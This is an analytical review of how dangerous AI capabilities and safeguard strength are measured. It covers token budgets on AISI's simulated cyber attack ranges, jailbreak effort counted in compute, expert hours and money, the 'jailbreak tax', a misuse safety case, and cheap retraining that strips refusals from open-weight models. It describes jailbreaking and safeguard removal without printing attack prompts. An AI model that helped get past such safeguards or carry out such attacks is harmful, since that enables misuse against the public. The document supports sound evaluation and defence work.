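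Token budgets can also affect how fast AI seems to be advancing. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model completes with a given reliability. AISI estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon of the best models on its hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours. For models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. One reason is that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. In AISI's data, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens.

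The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it extends a fitted curve past the data. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports that the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours. According to the same post, AISI had kept the 2.5-million-token limit partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon.

### Reach, efficiency and reliability

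A higher score can mean that a model solves new tasks, or that it solves familiar tasks more cheaply or more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues separated these possibilities:

- *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, a rule that excludes single lucky successes.
- *Efficiency* is how few output tokens a model needs to solve a task within its reach. Output tokens are those the model writes, as opposed to those it reads.
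- *Reliability* is the share of runs that succeed on tasks within its reach.

For each benchmark, they estimated how these quantities changed with a model's release date, allowing for the difficulty of the tasks. They scaled the dates so that a coefficient gives the whole change from the oldest model to the newest, for a task of average difficulty. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the coefficients were +0.488 for reach, −0.599 for efficiency and +0.218 for reliability. The efficiency coefficient refers to the base-10 logarithm of the token count, so −0.599 means that the newest model needed 10^−0.599, or about 25%, as many output tokens as the oldest. The other coefficients convert in the same way:

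| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Output tokens per solution | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | +48.8 | −75% | +21.8 |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | −33% | +14.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | −19% | +10.2 |
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | −32% (not significant) | +60.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +7% (not significant) | +22.3 |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | −49% | +0.9 (not significant) |

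In hacking, newer models gained on all three measures. On FrontierMath, reach and reliability each rose by about 60 points, but the token saving could be due to chance. AISI notes that, despite these average gains, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks, depending on the benchmark.

Efficiency covers only the tasks that a model can solve, and newer models can solve harder ones, so the FrontierMath result does not show that their ease stayed the same while their peak rose. Suppose an old model solves two of four tasks with 1 million tokens each. A new model solves the same two with 500,000 each and the other two with 20 million each. The average per solved task has risen from 1 million to 10.25 million, although the new model is easier to elicit on every task. Threshold effort correctly shows that the new model needs half as many tokens to solve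 two tasks and needs 20 million for a level that the old one never reached.

The regression reduces this problem by giving each task its own baseline number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model could solve. On the 27 capture-the-flag tasks that qualified, the efficiency coefficient shrank from −0.599 to −0.396, a saving of 60% instead of 75%. The saving grew slightly on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro and shrank on HealthBench. Humanity's Last Exam still showed no significant change. FrontierMath had only four such tasks, too few to analyse.

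Restricting the comparison to shared tasks makes it fairer but leaves out the hardest tasks, which only recent models can solve. All 27 shared hacking tasks were easy for the models tested, so the 60% figure does not cover harder tasks, where savings may be larger. In the full regression, the coefficient for the interaction between release date and task difficulty was +0.766. Higher difficulty values in this analysis denote easier tasks, so the formula implies that savings shrink as tasks get easier, although McFadyen and colleagues interpret the sign the opposite way.

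Their appendix also reports a simple measure of ease, the smallest budget at which a model's success rate passes 5%. They compared it with release dates using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. On the capture-the-flag tasks, τ was 0.944 for success at the maximum budget and −0.360 for the budget needed to pass 5%. The observed peak therefore rose with almost every release, while ease improved much less regularly. Five percent is a low threshold, and the result could differ at a threshold that corresponds to a serious attack.

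### Average progress and complete attacks

The Last Ones is a cyber attack scenario with 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, across about 20 computers. AISI built it, and *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) describes it. A model starts with access to the network but no passwords, and has to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and actions that would set off an alarm carry no penalty.

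AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten runs and finished the whole attack in three of them. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged only about 18. That is about two steps more than Opus 4.6's average, so most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the runs it finished.

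The average number of steps completed doesn't show how many runs finish the attack. On a 32-step attack, ten runs that all stop after step 16 have the same average as five complete attacks and five runs that fail at the start. An attacker who needs the stolen data benefits only from complete attacks. Partial progress is more useful to a skilled attacker who can take over where the model gets stuck.

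The token budget also affects the two measures differently. Models made progress with a few million tokens, but AISI found that none completed the attack with a limit below 30 million. A test capped at 10 million would have shown average progress rising but no complete attacks, and a reader could easily have concluded that the models were incapable of the full attack.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that AISI tested for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, was easy to elicit at a low level but had a low observed peak. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, so a comparison at that step would have ranked it first. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled.

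The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten runs, up from three, though with so few runs chance alone could easily produce that rise. For GPT-5.5, the technology news site The Decoder reported two complete attacks in ten runs, and AISI later reported three. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones by the time AISI published its results on open-weight models, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

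GPT-5.6 Sol then failed every attempt at a harder range, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The two newer OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. A high score on a weakly defended network was therefore a poor guide to performance on a better defended one, and a curve drawn for one network can't be used to predict results on the other.

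The models that solved Zero Energy also had some help from the set-up. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI disabled the models' safeguards and that no human or AI defender responded to the attacks. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI said that larger budgets, better scaffolding or a human helper could have improved the results.

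### Help as a unit of effort

Token counts don't include the effort of a human helper. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues estimated how many bits of expert guidance an agent would need to complete a task it couldn't do alone. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. An expert who picks the best of an agent's eight proposed actions supplies at most log₂8 = 3 bits, and ten such choices supply at most 30.

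This measure distinguishes between failures that look identical in a success rate. An agent that needs 3 bits of help is close to completing the task, while one that needs 300 is far from it, yet both score zero without help. But the number of bits doesn't show how much skill the helper needs. A choice that takes an experienced hacker a few seconds may be impossible for a beginner.

The feedback in McFadyen and colleagues' study is a simple form of help: each message indicates only whether an answer is right, which is at most one bit of information. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing resubmission raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Models achieved 90% of the gain with feedback by their thirteenth submission, after about a dozen bits. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no significant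 effect on eventual success on FrontierMath, TerminalBench or HealthBench.

AISI's network tests have varied the number of tokens models can use much more than the help they receive. Help Net Security reports that AISI did not measure how much the models on Zero Energy could help a human attacker. AISI also could not tell whether models that got stuck on The Last Ones lacked the hacking skill for one step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Giving models progressively larger hints could help show which. If a small hint let a model finish, one hard step was probably the obstacle, but if the model soon got stuck again, the problem was probably more general.

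### Reporting a range of budgets

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting how capability changes with computing, over a range of budgets wide enough to cover both poorly funded and well-funded attackers. They also ask testers to document feedback, the number of submissions and how tokens were divided between runs, and to compare old and new models at the same budgets. Where possible, they want testers to say whether a gain came from reach, efficiency or reliability.

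AISI kept a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens so that its results would be comparable over time. A curve that extends to 50 million tokens also allows this comparison, because it includes the result at 2.5 million.

Cost is a stronger objection. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised success rates on its hacking tasks by about the same amount, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the last. But the average run with a 50-million-token limit cost only about $10. At that price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost around $3,550 per model, which a government institute or a large developer can easily afford. If success rates kept rising up to billions of tokens, measuring them would be much more expensive. AISI is therefore trying to predict results at high budgets from cheaper runs and to define a *minimum informative budget*, based on whether a model's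 performance has stopped rising.

### How a costly peak becomes easy

Falling prices move capabilities from the expensive end of the curve to the cheap end. AISI's partner Irregular proposed measuring the *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If c is the price per token, e the average number of tokens per attempt and p the chance of success, then:

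cost per success = c·e / p

The average cost of a success falls if tokens get cheaper, if the model uses fewer of them or if it succeeds more often. For example, an attack that takes 50 million tokens per attempt at $1 per million and works 10% of the time costs an average of $500 per success. If the token price and the number of tokens both halve and the success rate doubles, the cost falls to $62.50. If a task is beyond the model's reach, the success rate is zero and cheaper tokens don't help.

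A smaller token budget can use fewer tokens per success even when a larger one succeeds more often. AISI and Irregular found that as the token limit rises, tokens used per success first fall, because very short runs rarely succeed, and then rise, because runs that still fail use more tokens. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every run used its full budget, the short runs would average 40 million tokens per success and the long ones 167 million. However, repeating short runs would save tokens only on tasks that the model has some chance of solving within 2 million tokens.

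The median cost of solving the Zero Energy range recently fell by 61% from one model to its successor. Help Net Security gives a median cost per solution of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run cost about $50. Both models solved the range in every completed run, so the results showed a difference in cost and time but not which model had the higher peak performance.

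Comparisons between closed and open-weight models give very different estimates of how fast costs fall. AISI compared two pairs of models, using hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, about 2.5 times as much as GLM-5.2 ($6.12), which was released four months later. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro ($0.28), which was released five months later. Two pairs with such different results can't establish a general rate. AISI also used the developers' advertised prices, which may reflect business decisions as well as computing costs, and the actual cost of an open-weight model depends on who runs it.

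These figures also show that comparisons of ease can depend on whether it is measured in tokens or money. A 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens at about $2.30 per million, nearly 200 times DeepSeek V4-Pro's cost per token. A model that needs ten times as many tokens as another could still be much cheaper to misuse.

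The comparison covers only tasks that both models solved every time, so it does not show that the most advanced attacks have become cheap. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5 on the narrow hacking tasks, but it fell below the older Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. An attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but this would help only if DeepSeek had some chance of completing the attack. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, with the larger gap on long simulated attacks.

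## Experiments that measure how much effort safeguards withstand

AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the Zero Energy tests, but members of the public would have to get past them. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should have stopped, and an *attack type* is a family of jailbreaks that work in the same way. Researchers have measured how much computing, expert time and money jailbreaks take. They have also tested whether jailbreaking makes a model less capable.

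### Computing as a measure of resistance

Tests of safeguards usually report a success rate, the share of harmful requests that a type of attack gets the model to answer within a fixed number of attempts. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* that this rate hides the attacker's effort. If one model answers every request on the first attempt and another on the tenth, both have a success rate of 100% after ten attempts. They propose measuring effort in floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs when it runs a model.

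The experiments tested three types of attack, which required low, medium and high amounts of computing per attempt. The targets were open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. The attacker had up to ten attempts at each request. Another language model judged the answers, and the attack stopped as soon as it judged one unsafe.

The results form a *risk-compute curve*, which plots the share of requests that succeed within a given number of attempts against the average compute used per request, including failures. Suppose an attacker makes four requests and each attempt takes 10 trillion operations. Two requests succeed at the first attempt, one succeeds at the third, and one fails all ten times. With a limit of one attempt, the risk is 50% at an average of 10 trillion operations per request. With a limit of three, the risk is 75% at 20 trillion. With a limit of ten, the risk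 is still 75%, but the average rises to 37.5 trillion because the attacker keeps retrying the request that never succeeds.

Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise each curve with two numbers. *Compute to 50% risk* is a threshold effort, the average compute used at the first tested limit where at least half of the requests succeed. *Average efficiency* is meant to measure the risk an attacker gains per operation. They define it as the area under the curve divided by the total compute, but that formula gives an average success rate. They seem to have divided by compute a second time, because they report the values in risk per trillion operations. The values can still rank models under one attack type.

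The table gives results for 200 harmful requests. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, and Tulu3-SFT is an 8-billion-parameter model that was trained on example answers but has not gone through the later stages of training.

| Model | Attack type | Success within ten attempts | Compute to 50% risk (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Medium-cost | 99% | 15.5 |
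| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Medium-cost | 97% | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Low-cost | 86% | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | Low-cost | 83% | 24.5 |
| Tulu3-SFT | Medium-cost | 42% | Not reached |
| Tulu3-SFT | High-cost | 31% | Not reached |

Attacks succeed at nearly the same rate against the two Qwen2.5 models, but took more than twice as much computing to reach 50% success against the larger one. Two attack types never reached 50% against Tulu3-SFT. Ehghaghi and colleagues record the computing required in such cases as infinite, but ten attempts are too few to show that. Of these two types, the medium-compute one still gained seven times as much risk per operation, on average, as the high-compute one.

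The low-compute type did reach a 50% success rate on Tulu3-SFT, at 52.4 trillion operations. Later training made the model easier to jailbreak. The compute used fell to 40.9 trillion operations after the next training stage and 25.7 trillion after the final stage, while the success rate rose to 67% and then 90%.

Extra safety training had mixed effects on Qwen3-4B. Against the medium-cost type, the original was more resistant at small budgets and the safety-trained version at large ones, so a test at a single budget could have favoured either. Against the high-cost type, the safety-trained version did worse throughout. That type reached 50% on the safety-trained version with 189 trillion operations but never reached 50% on the original.

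### What a count of operations leaves out

A larger model uses more compute to write the same answer, so attacking it takes more operations even if it is no more resistant. Under the high-compute attack type, compute to 50% risk rose twentyfold, from 20.0 trillion operations for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 399.7 trillion for the largest. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, and this attack type uses nearly all its compute to run the target model, so size alone could explain most of the increase. Resistance also improved somewhat, since the success rate fell from 99% to 73%.

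Size explains less of the difference between the two Qwen2.5 models in the table. By the formula Ehghaghi and colleagues use, ten answers from the larger model would take at most about 17 trillion more operations than ten from the smaller one. The actual gap was 18.4 trillion, even though the attack probably reached 50% well before the tenth attempt, so it most likely needed more attempts against the larger model.

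Models of equal size allow a cleaner comparison. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL took 16% more compute than Qwen3-4B under the low-cost type, and 21% more on a second set of 100 requests. In both cases, the 95% confidence intervals for compute don't overlap, while those for the success rates do. Measuring compute can therefore show a difference that success rates don't, though the difference here is small.

The totals also include the judge's compute, which an attacker who can read the answers doesn't need. Ten answers from the smallest model take at most about 3 trillion operations, but its compute to 50% risk under the low-cost type was 8.2 trillion, so the judge must have used more than half of that total. The exact amount is unclear. The text lengths given for the judge imply about 29 to 35 trillion operations per verdict, more than the entire total for several models, so the lengths and the totals can't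 both be right.

Someone who uses a model over the internet pays the provider's price for tokens, however many operations the model performs to produce them. The factor that converts operations into money, energy or time depends on the hardware and the contract, although Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that it is fixed. AISI's hacking tests included two models whose prices per token differed nearly 200-fold, so a ranking by operations could easily reverse if it were made by price instead.

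These amounts of computing are also too small to deter anyone. A run of 200 requests with the low-cost or medium-cost type took 30 to 60 minutes on one graphics processor, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. The high-cost type took at most three minutes per request. An attacker's time and skill would be much greater obstacles, but counting operations doesn't measure either.

A success in this study means only that a small language model classified the tested model's answer as compliant. This judge was given at most the first 1,500 characters of an answer and did not check whether the answer was correct or useful. One of the successes that Ehghaghi and colleagues print is a harmless guide to downloading open-source software, from a test that began with a request about piracy.

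An average over all kinds of harm can also hide weak resistance in a category that matters for dangerous capabilities. For Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, reaching 50% under the low-cost type took about five times as much computing for harassment requests as for cybercrime requests, so the overall figure overstates the model's resistance to cybercrime requests.

### Resistance, compliance and severity

*FUSE* looks at both resistance and the content of the answers. Its researchers gave 12 commercial models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi families three tests in chemistry and biology:

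- *Knowledge*: 3,773 multiple-choice questions, most of them on ordinary science.
- *Resistance to pressure*: 298 conversations in which an automated tester pressed for harmful help over five rounds. A judge model scored each conversation from 0 to 100, with higher scores for stronger resistance.
- *Severity*: 200 open-ended questions. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how complete and usable its hazardous content was, and the researchers reported this score together with the share of questions that the model did not answer.

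The average severity of a model's answers is hard to interpret without the share of questions it answered. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered every question, with an average severity of 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld 10.5% of its answers, and the rest had an average severity of 77.1. Multiplying severity by the share answered gives almost the same result for both models, 69.6 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 69.0 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. However, someone who can rephrase a refused question may get more from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

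The rank correlation was 0.557 between knowledge and resistance, 0.469 between knowledge and severity, and 0.326 between resistance and severity. None remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. With only 12 models, the tests could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

*FUSE* found no sign that more resistant models give milder answers when they comply, which would appear as a negative correlation between resistance and severity. Claude Opus 4.8 tied for the highest resistance score, 99.6, and had the highest severity, 78.0. But the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.28 to 0.78, so a weak negative correlation is still possible. The severity scores are also weak evidence of what an attacker would get from a model after breaking down its resistance, because they come from questions asked separately from the pressured conversations.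 The models answered 77% to 100% of these questions without any attack, and 84 of the 200 came from a test of laboratory safety.

The scores from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, are unreliable as absolute measurements. Three experts rated 50 conversations and 50 answers, and the judge scored an average of 23.8 points higher than they did on resistance and 18.4 points higher on severity. It typically overrated resistance by 3.5 points on conversations that most of the experts considered safe, and by 46 points on those that most considered unsafe. It also rated the severity of answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher than five other judge models did on average. All 12 tested models fall within 8.6 points of one another on severity, so small differences in rank may come from the judge.

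Some of the resistance comes from the service rather than the model. Three Claude Opus models returned an empty reply in 68% to 79% of conversation rounds, probably because a filter had removed the answer, and *FUSE* counts an empty reply as a refusal. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 have almost identical knowledge scores but differ by 29.7 points in resistance. Leaving out conversations in which Opus 4 gave no visible reply shrinks the gap to 12.6 points. An attacker has to get past the filter as well as the model's training, but a provider can change or remove the filter without changing the model.

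The rate at which a model complies doesn't measure how much effort its safeguards withstand. *FUSE* put every model through the same five rounds, so its results can't distinguish a model that would comply in the sixth round from one that would refuse for a thousand. Similarly, a model that answers 10% of harmful questions might answer the rest when asked a second time, or might never answer them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused one hazardous request in the first round and supplied a complete protocol by the fifth. *FUSE* logged every round, so it could have reported the round in which each model first complied, with "not reached" for those that didn't comply within five. That would have measured effort, although five rounds is a very low limit.

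### Expert hours and money

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a *universal jailbreak*, one that works on nearly any harmful request. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that this time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's announcement of AISI's December 2025 trends report, describes the increase as roughly 40-fold between model generations. The experts still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

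If each of those times comes from a single search, luck could explain part of the increase. If the two models were equally hard to jailbreak and the experts had the same chance of success in every minute, there would still be about a 2% chance that the second search lasted at least 42 times as long as the first. Safeguards very probably improved, but the true improvement could be much smaller or larger than 40-fold.

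Resistance also varied by subject. According to Davies, experts needed 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers seem to have protected the most dangerous subjects most heavily, the opposite of the pattern in Qwen3-4B-SafeRL. A model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak. Davies attributed the gains to the work developers put into safeguards.

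Expert hours reflect an attacker's real effort better than operations do, because they include time spent thinking and on failed attempts. But they measure only the time it takes to find a jailbreak, and once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes until the developer blocks it. The hours also depend on the testers' experience. A beginner might need weeks or never succeed, while a team that has already broken ten models will probably break the next one faster. As testers gain experience, safeguards could therefore improve without the number of hours rising. Timing also stops when the model complies, so the hours don't measure whether its answers are correct.

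Measuring effort in money lets researchers compare attackers who combine labour and computing in different ways. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold between models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a lower bound and applies only to the attacks that FAR.AI tried.

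### When jailbreaking makes answers worse

A jailbreak can succeed and still produce poor answers. To measure this, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, needed questions with known answers that a model would refuse. They took harmless mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, and made models refuse them by instruction, by retraining or by rewording the problems to sound dangerous. They then applied eight attack types and compared the models' accuracy with what it had been before:

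jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect the tax.

The tax reached 92% under the worst attack type. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of primary-school mathematics problems, and a tax of 91% on that test left it solving about 8%. Other attack types barely reduced the same model's accuracy. The refusals had therefore left its ability intact, and the loss came from how some jailbreaks bypass them.

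Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack type succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy. One type got Llama 3.1 70B to answer fewer than 20% of the biology questions but barely reduced its accuracy. Another got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer over 99% of the reworded mathematics problems, but the jailbreak tax (the relative loss of accuracy) reached 26%. The easiest way past a model's safeguards can therefore lead to lower peak performance than a harder one, and success rates alone would not show this difference.

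In 2025, larger models seemed to lose as much accuracy when jailbroken as smaller ones. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all lost similar amounts under most attack types. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study at Anthropic, found that more capable models lost less. It tested five Claude models with 28 attack types on five sets of science questions, mainly in biology. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%.

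Both studies may be right. Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama models of different sizes from one generation, whereas the Claude models also differed in training and in how much they could reason before answering. Most of the attack types in the Anthropic study came from experienced testers who had worked against deployed safeguards, while Nikolić and colleagues used published academic attacks. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each attack type and question set, as a determined attacker might. Their results are better evidence about current models and skilled attackers, but cover only one developer's models. As Anthropic employees, the researchers had little reason to understate the tax, since a high tax would have made the company's safeguards look more protective.

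Even when jailbreaking does reduce a model's accuracy, the loss may do little to hinder an attacker. Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning still scored higher on all five question sets after jailbreaking than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

On 25 harmful biology requests, the strongest attack type got past the filters of the three protected models 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Some other types got past the filters 52% to 92% of the time but reduced accuracy by about a third. Zhu and colleagues associate the strongest type with well-resourced attackers. If poorly funded attackers have to rely on the other types, the loss of accuracy will lower the peak performance they can reach, but not the peak for attackers with more resources.

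The tax is also larger on tasks that require more reasoning. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on the question set that depended most on reasoning and 12.0% on the one that depended least. In a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as an agent, a subset of the attack types reduced performance by an average of 40%. Multiple-choice questions may therefore understate how much a jailbreak reduces performance on a long practical task, where one early mistake can make all the later steps fail. But the agent test is too limited to support a claim of safety, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax when they argue that a model is safe.

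### From effort to risk

The time a safeguard withstands attack, whether ten minutes or seven hours, matters only if it changes what attackers do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate risk from the effort needed to bypass safeguards. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns a hypothetical AI assistant and *novices*, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

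The developer first asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. Each member of a red team then tries to get the model to answer them, which produces a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. The developer scores each answer from 0 for no help to 1 for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. A jailbreak that makes answers worse therefore earns only partial credit, and the developer can measure this loss of quality, called the jailbreak tax, instead of assuming it. If a red-team member does something that would get a real user banned, the developer adds the time needed to open a new account. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the time tested.

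An *uplift model* converts this time into risk. It needs an estimate of how long novices would persist and another of how their chance of success depends on the time they spend. Suppose 100 novices a year attempt an attack, of whom 80 give up after one month and 20 after six. Getting past the safeguards takes a month, so the 80 have no time left to use the assistant and might as well work without it, while the 20 have five months left. With invented chances of success, the calculation is:

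| | Chance of success for the 80 | Chance of success for the 20 | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.28 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 1.80 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.98 |

The assistant adds 1.52 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.70 with them. The safeguards stop it from helping most attackers, who give up quickly, but do little against the few who persist, and those few now account for all of the added risk. If someone publishes a working jailbreak, getting past the safeguards takes minutes instead of a month, and the added risk returns to about 1.52. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep searching for jailbreaks after release, pay outsiders to report them, and respond before the estimated risk passes a fixed limit. They use one month as a placeholder for the response time.

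Clymer and colleagues count a novice's effort as an attempt at misuse only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The seven hours AISI's experts needed is less than a tenth of two 40-hour weeks, so a novice who could match them would hardly be deterred. One who needed ten times as long would use up most of the two weeks. A novice with nearly $30,000 may still be able to get past the safeguards of a model that withstands $14,000 worth of attacks, although the misuse itself would also cost money.

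A developer can check some of the safety case's assumptions, for example by recruiting novices to test whether its red team is more skilled than they are. The weakest assumption is that the uplift model does not underestimate the risk, because the model relies partly on experts' guesses about how many people would attempt an attack and how long they would persist. If 40 of the 100 novices were patient instead of 20, the added risk with safeguards would double to 1.40 successful attacks a year, and no test of the assistant or its safeguards would reveal the mistake. Trials with volunteers could improve the estimated chances of success, but nobody can recruit a representative sample of would-be attackers and measure how long they take to give up.

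## Experiments that retrain the model

Someone who has a model's weights can retrain it once and keep a copy that no longer refuses, so they don't need a jailbreak. Retraining can also make the model better at a dangerous task, whereas a jailbreak at best gives access to skills the model already has. Two common methods are *supervised training*, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers, and *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones.

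Retraining is the strongest common test of a model's peak performance because it doesn't depend on finding the right prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) points out that nobody can try every input, so the worst behaviour testers find by prompting is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Testers can combine retraining with other kinds of elicitation, such as giving the model more tokens, tools or attempts. The same study found that the success of some attacks on a model's weights or activations correlated with the success of prompt-based attacks that the researchers had set aside for comparison. Retraining tests may therefore be informative even about models that outsiders can only prompt.

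Researchers also measure ease of elicitation by the amount of retraining needed, which they count in examples, money, training steps (each adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples) and GPU hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). The developer of a closed model can spare testers some of this work by supplying a version without safeguards, as OpenAI did for the tests in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The amount of retraining needed matters most for an open-weight model, because anyone can retrain it and the developer can't undo the changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concluded that a worst-case assessment of such a model has to cover malicious retraining, but that how to estimate the worst case rigorously remains unclear.

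### The price of compliance

Removing an open-weight model's refusals seems to be cheap. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation of one such model, Kimi K2.5. With about 10 hours of work and less than $500 of computing, an expert cut the model's refusals on standard tests of harmful requests from 100% to 5%. Even if the expert charged $200 an hour, the total would be under $2,500. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for the two most resistant closed models it tested. The comparison is only rough because the two figures come from different requests and different definitions of success.

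RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the researcher Steph Guerra, reports a similar result without figures. Her team tested several open-weight models comparable in capability to leading closed models, and found it trivial and cheap to remove their safeguards. She cautions that getting information out of a model is only one small step towards a biological attack.

Although computing is cheap, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, so highly motivated actors are the main concern. However, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that AI agents can increasingly do the engineering, which would leave cost rather than skill as the main barrier.

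A retrained model that rarely refuses requests may also have become less capable. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defences against malicious retraining, counts an attack as successful only if the model complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability. The Kimi K2.5 figures measure compliance but not general capability.

### OpenAI's search for a peak

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of, for example, millions of dollars. This adversary could retrain gpt-oss but could not build an equally good model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning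 methods to train the model to comply with harmful requests, answer questions relevant to biological threats, and hack.

Training the model to comply reduced refusals to nearly zero and could do so without lowering its scores on general tests. For biology, Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with a non-refusing version of OpenAI's closed model o3 and with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models that they did not retrain.

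The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four main biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but on most of the main tests, another open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss did before retraining.

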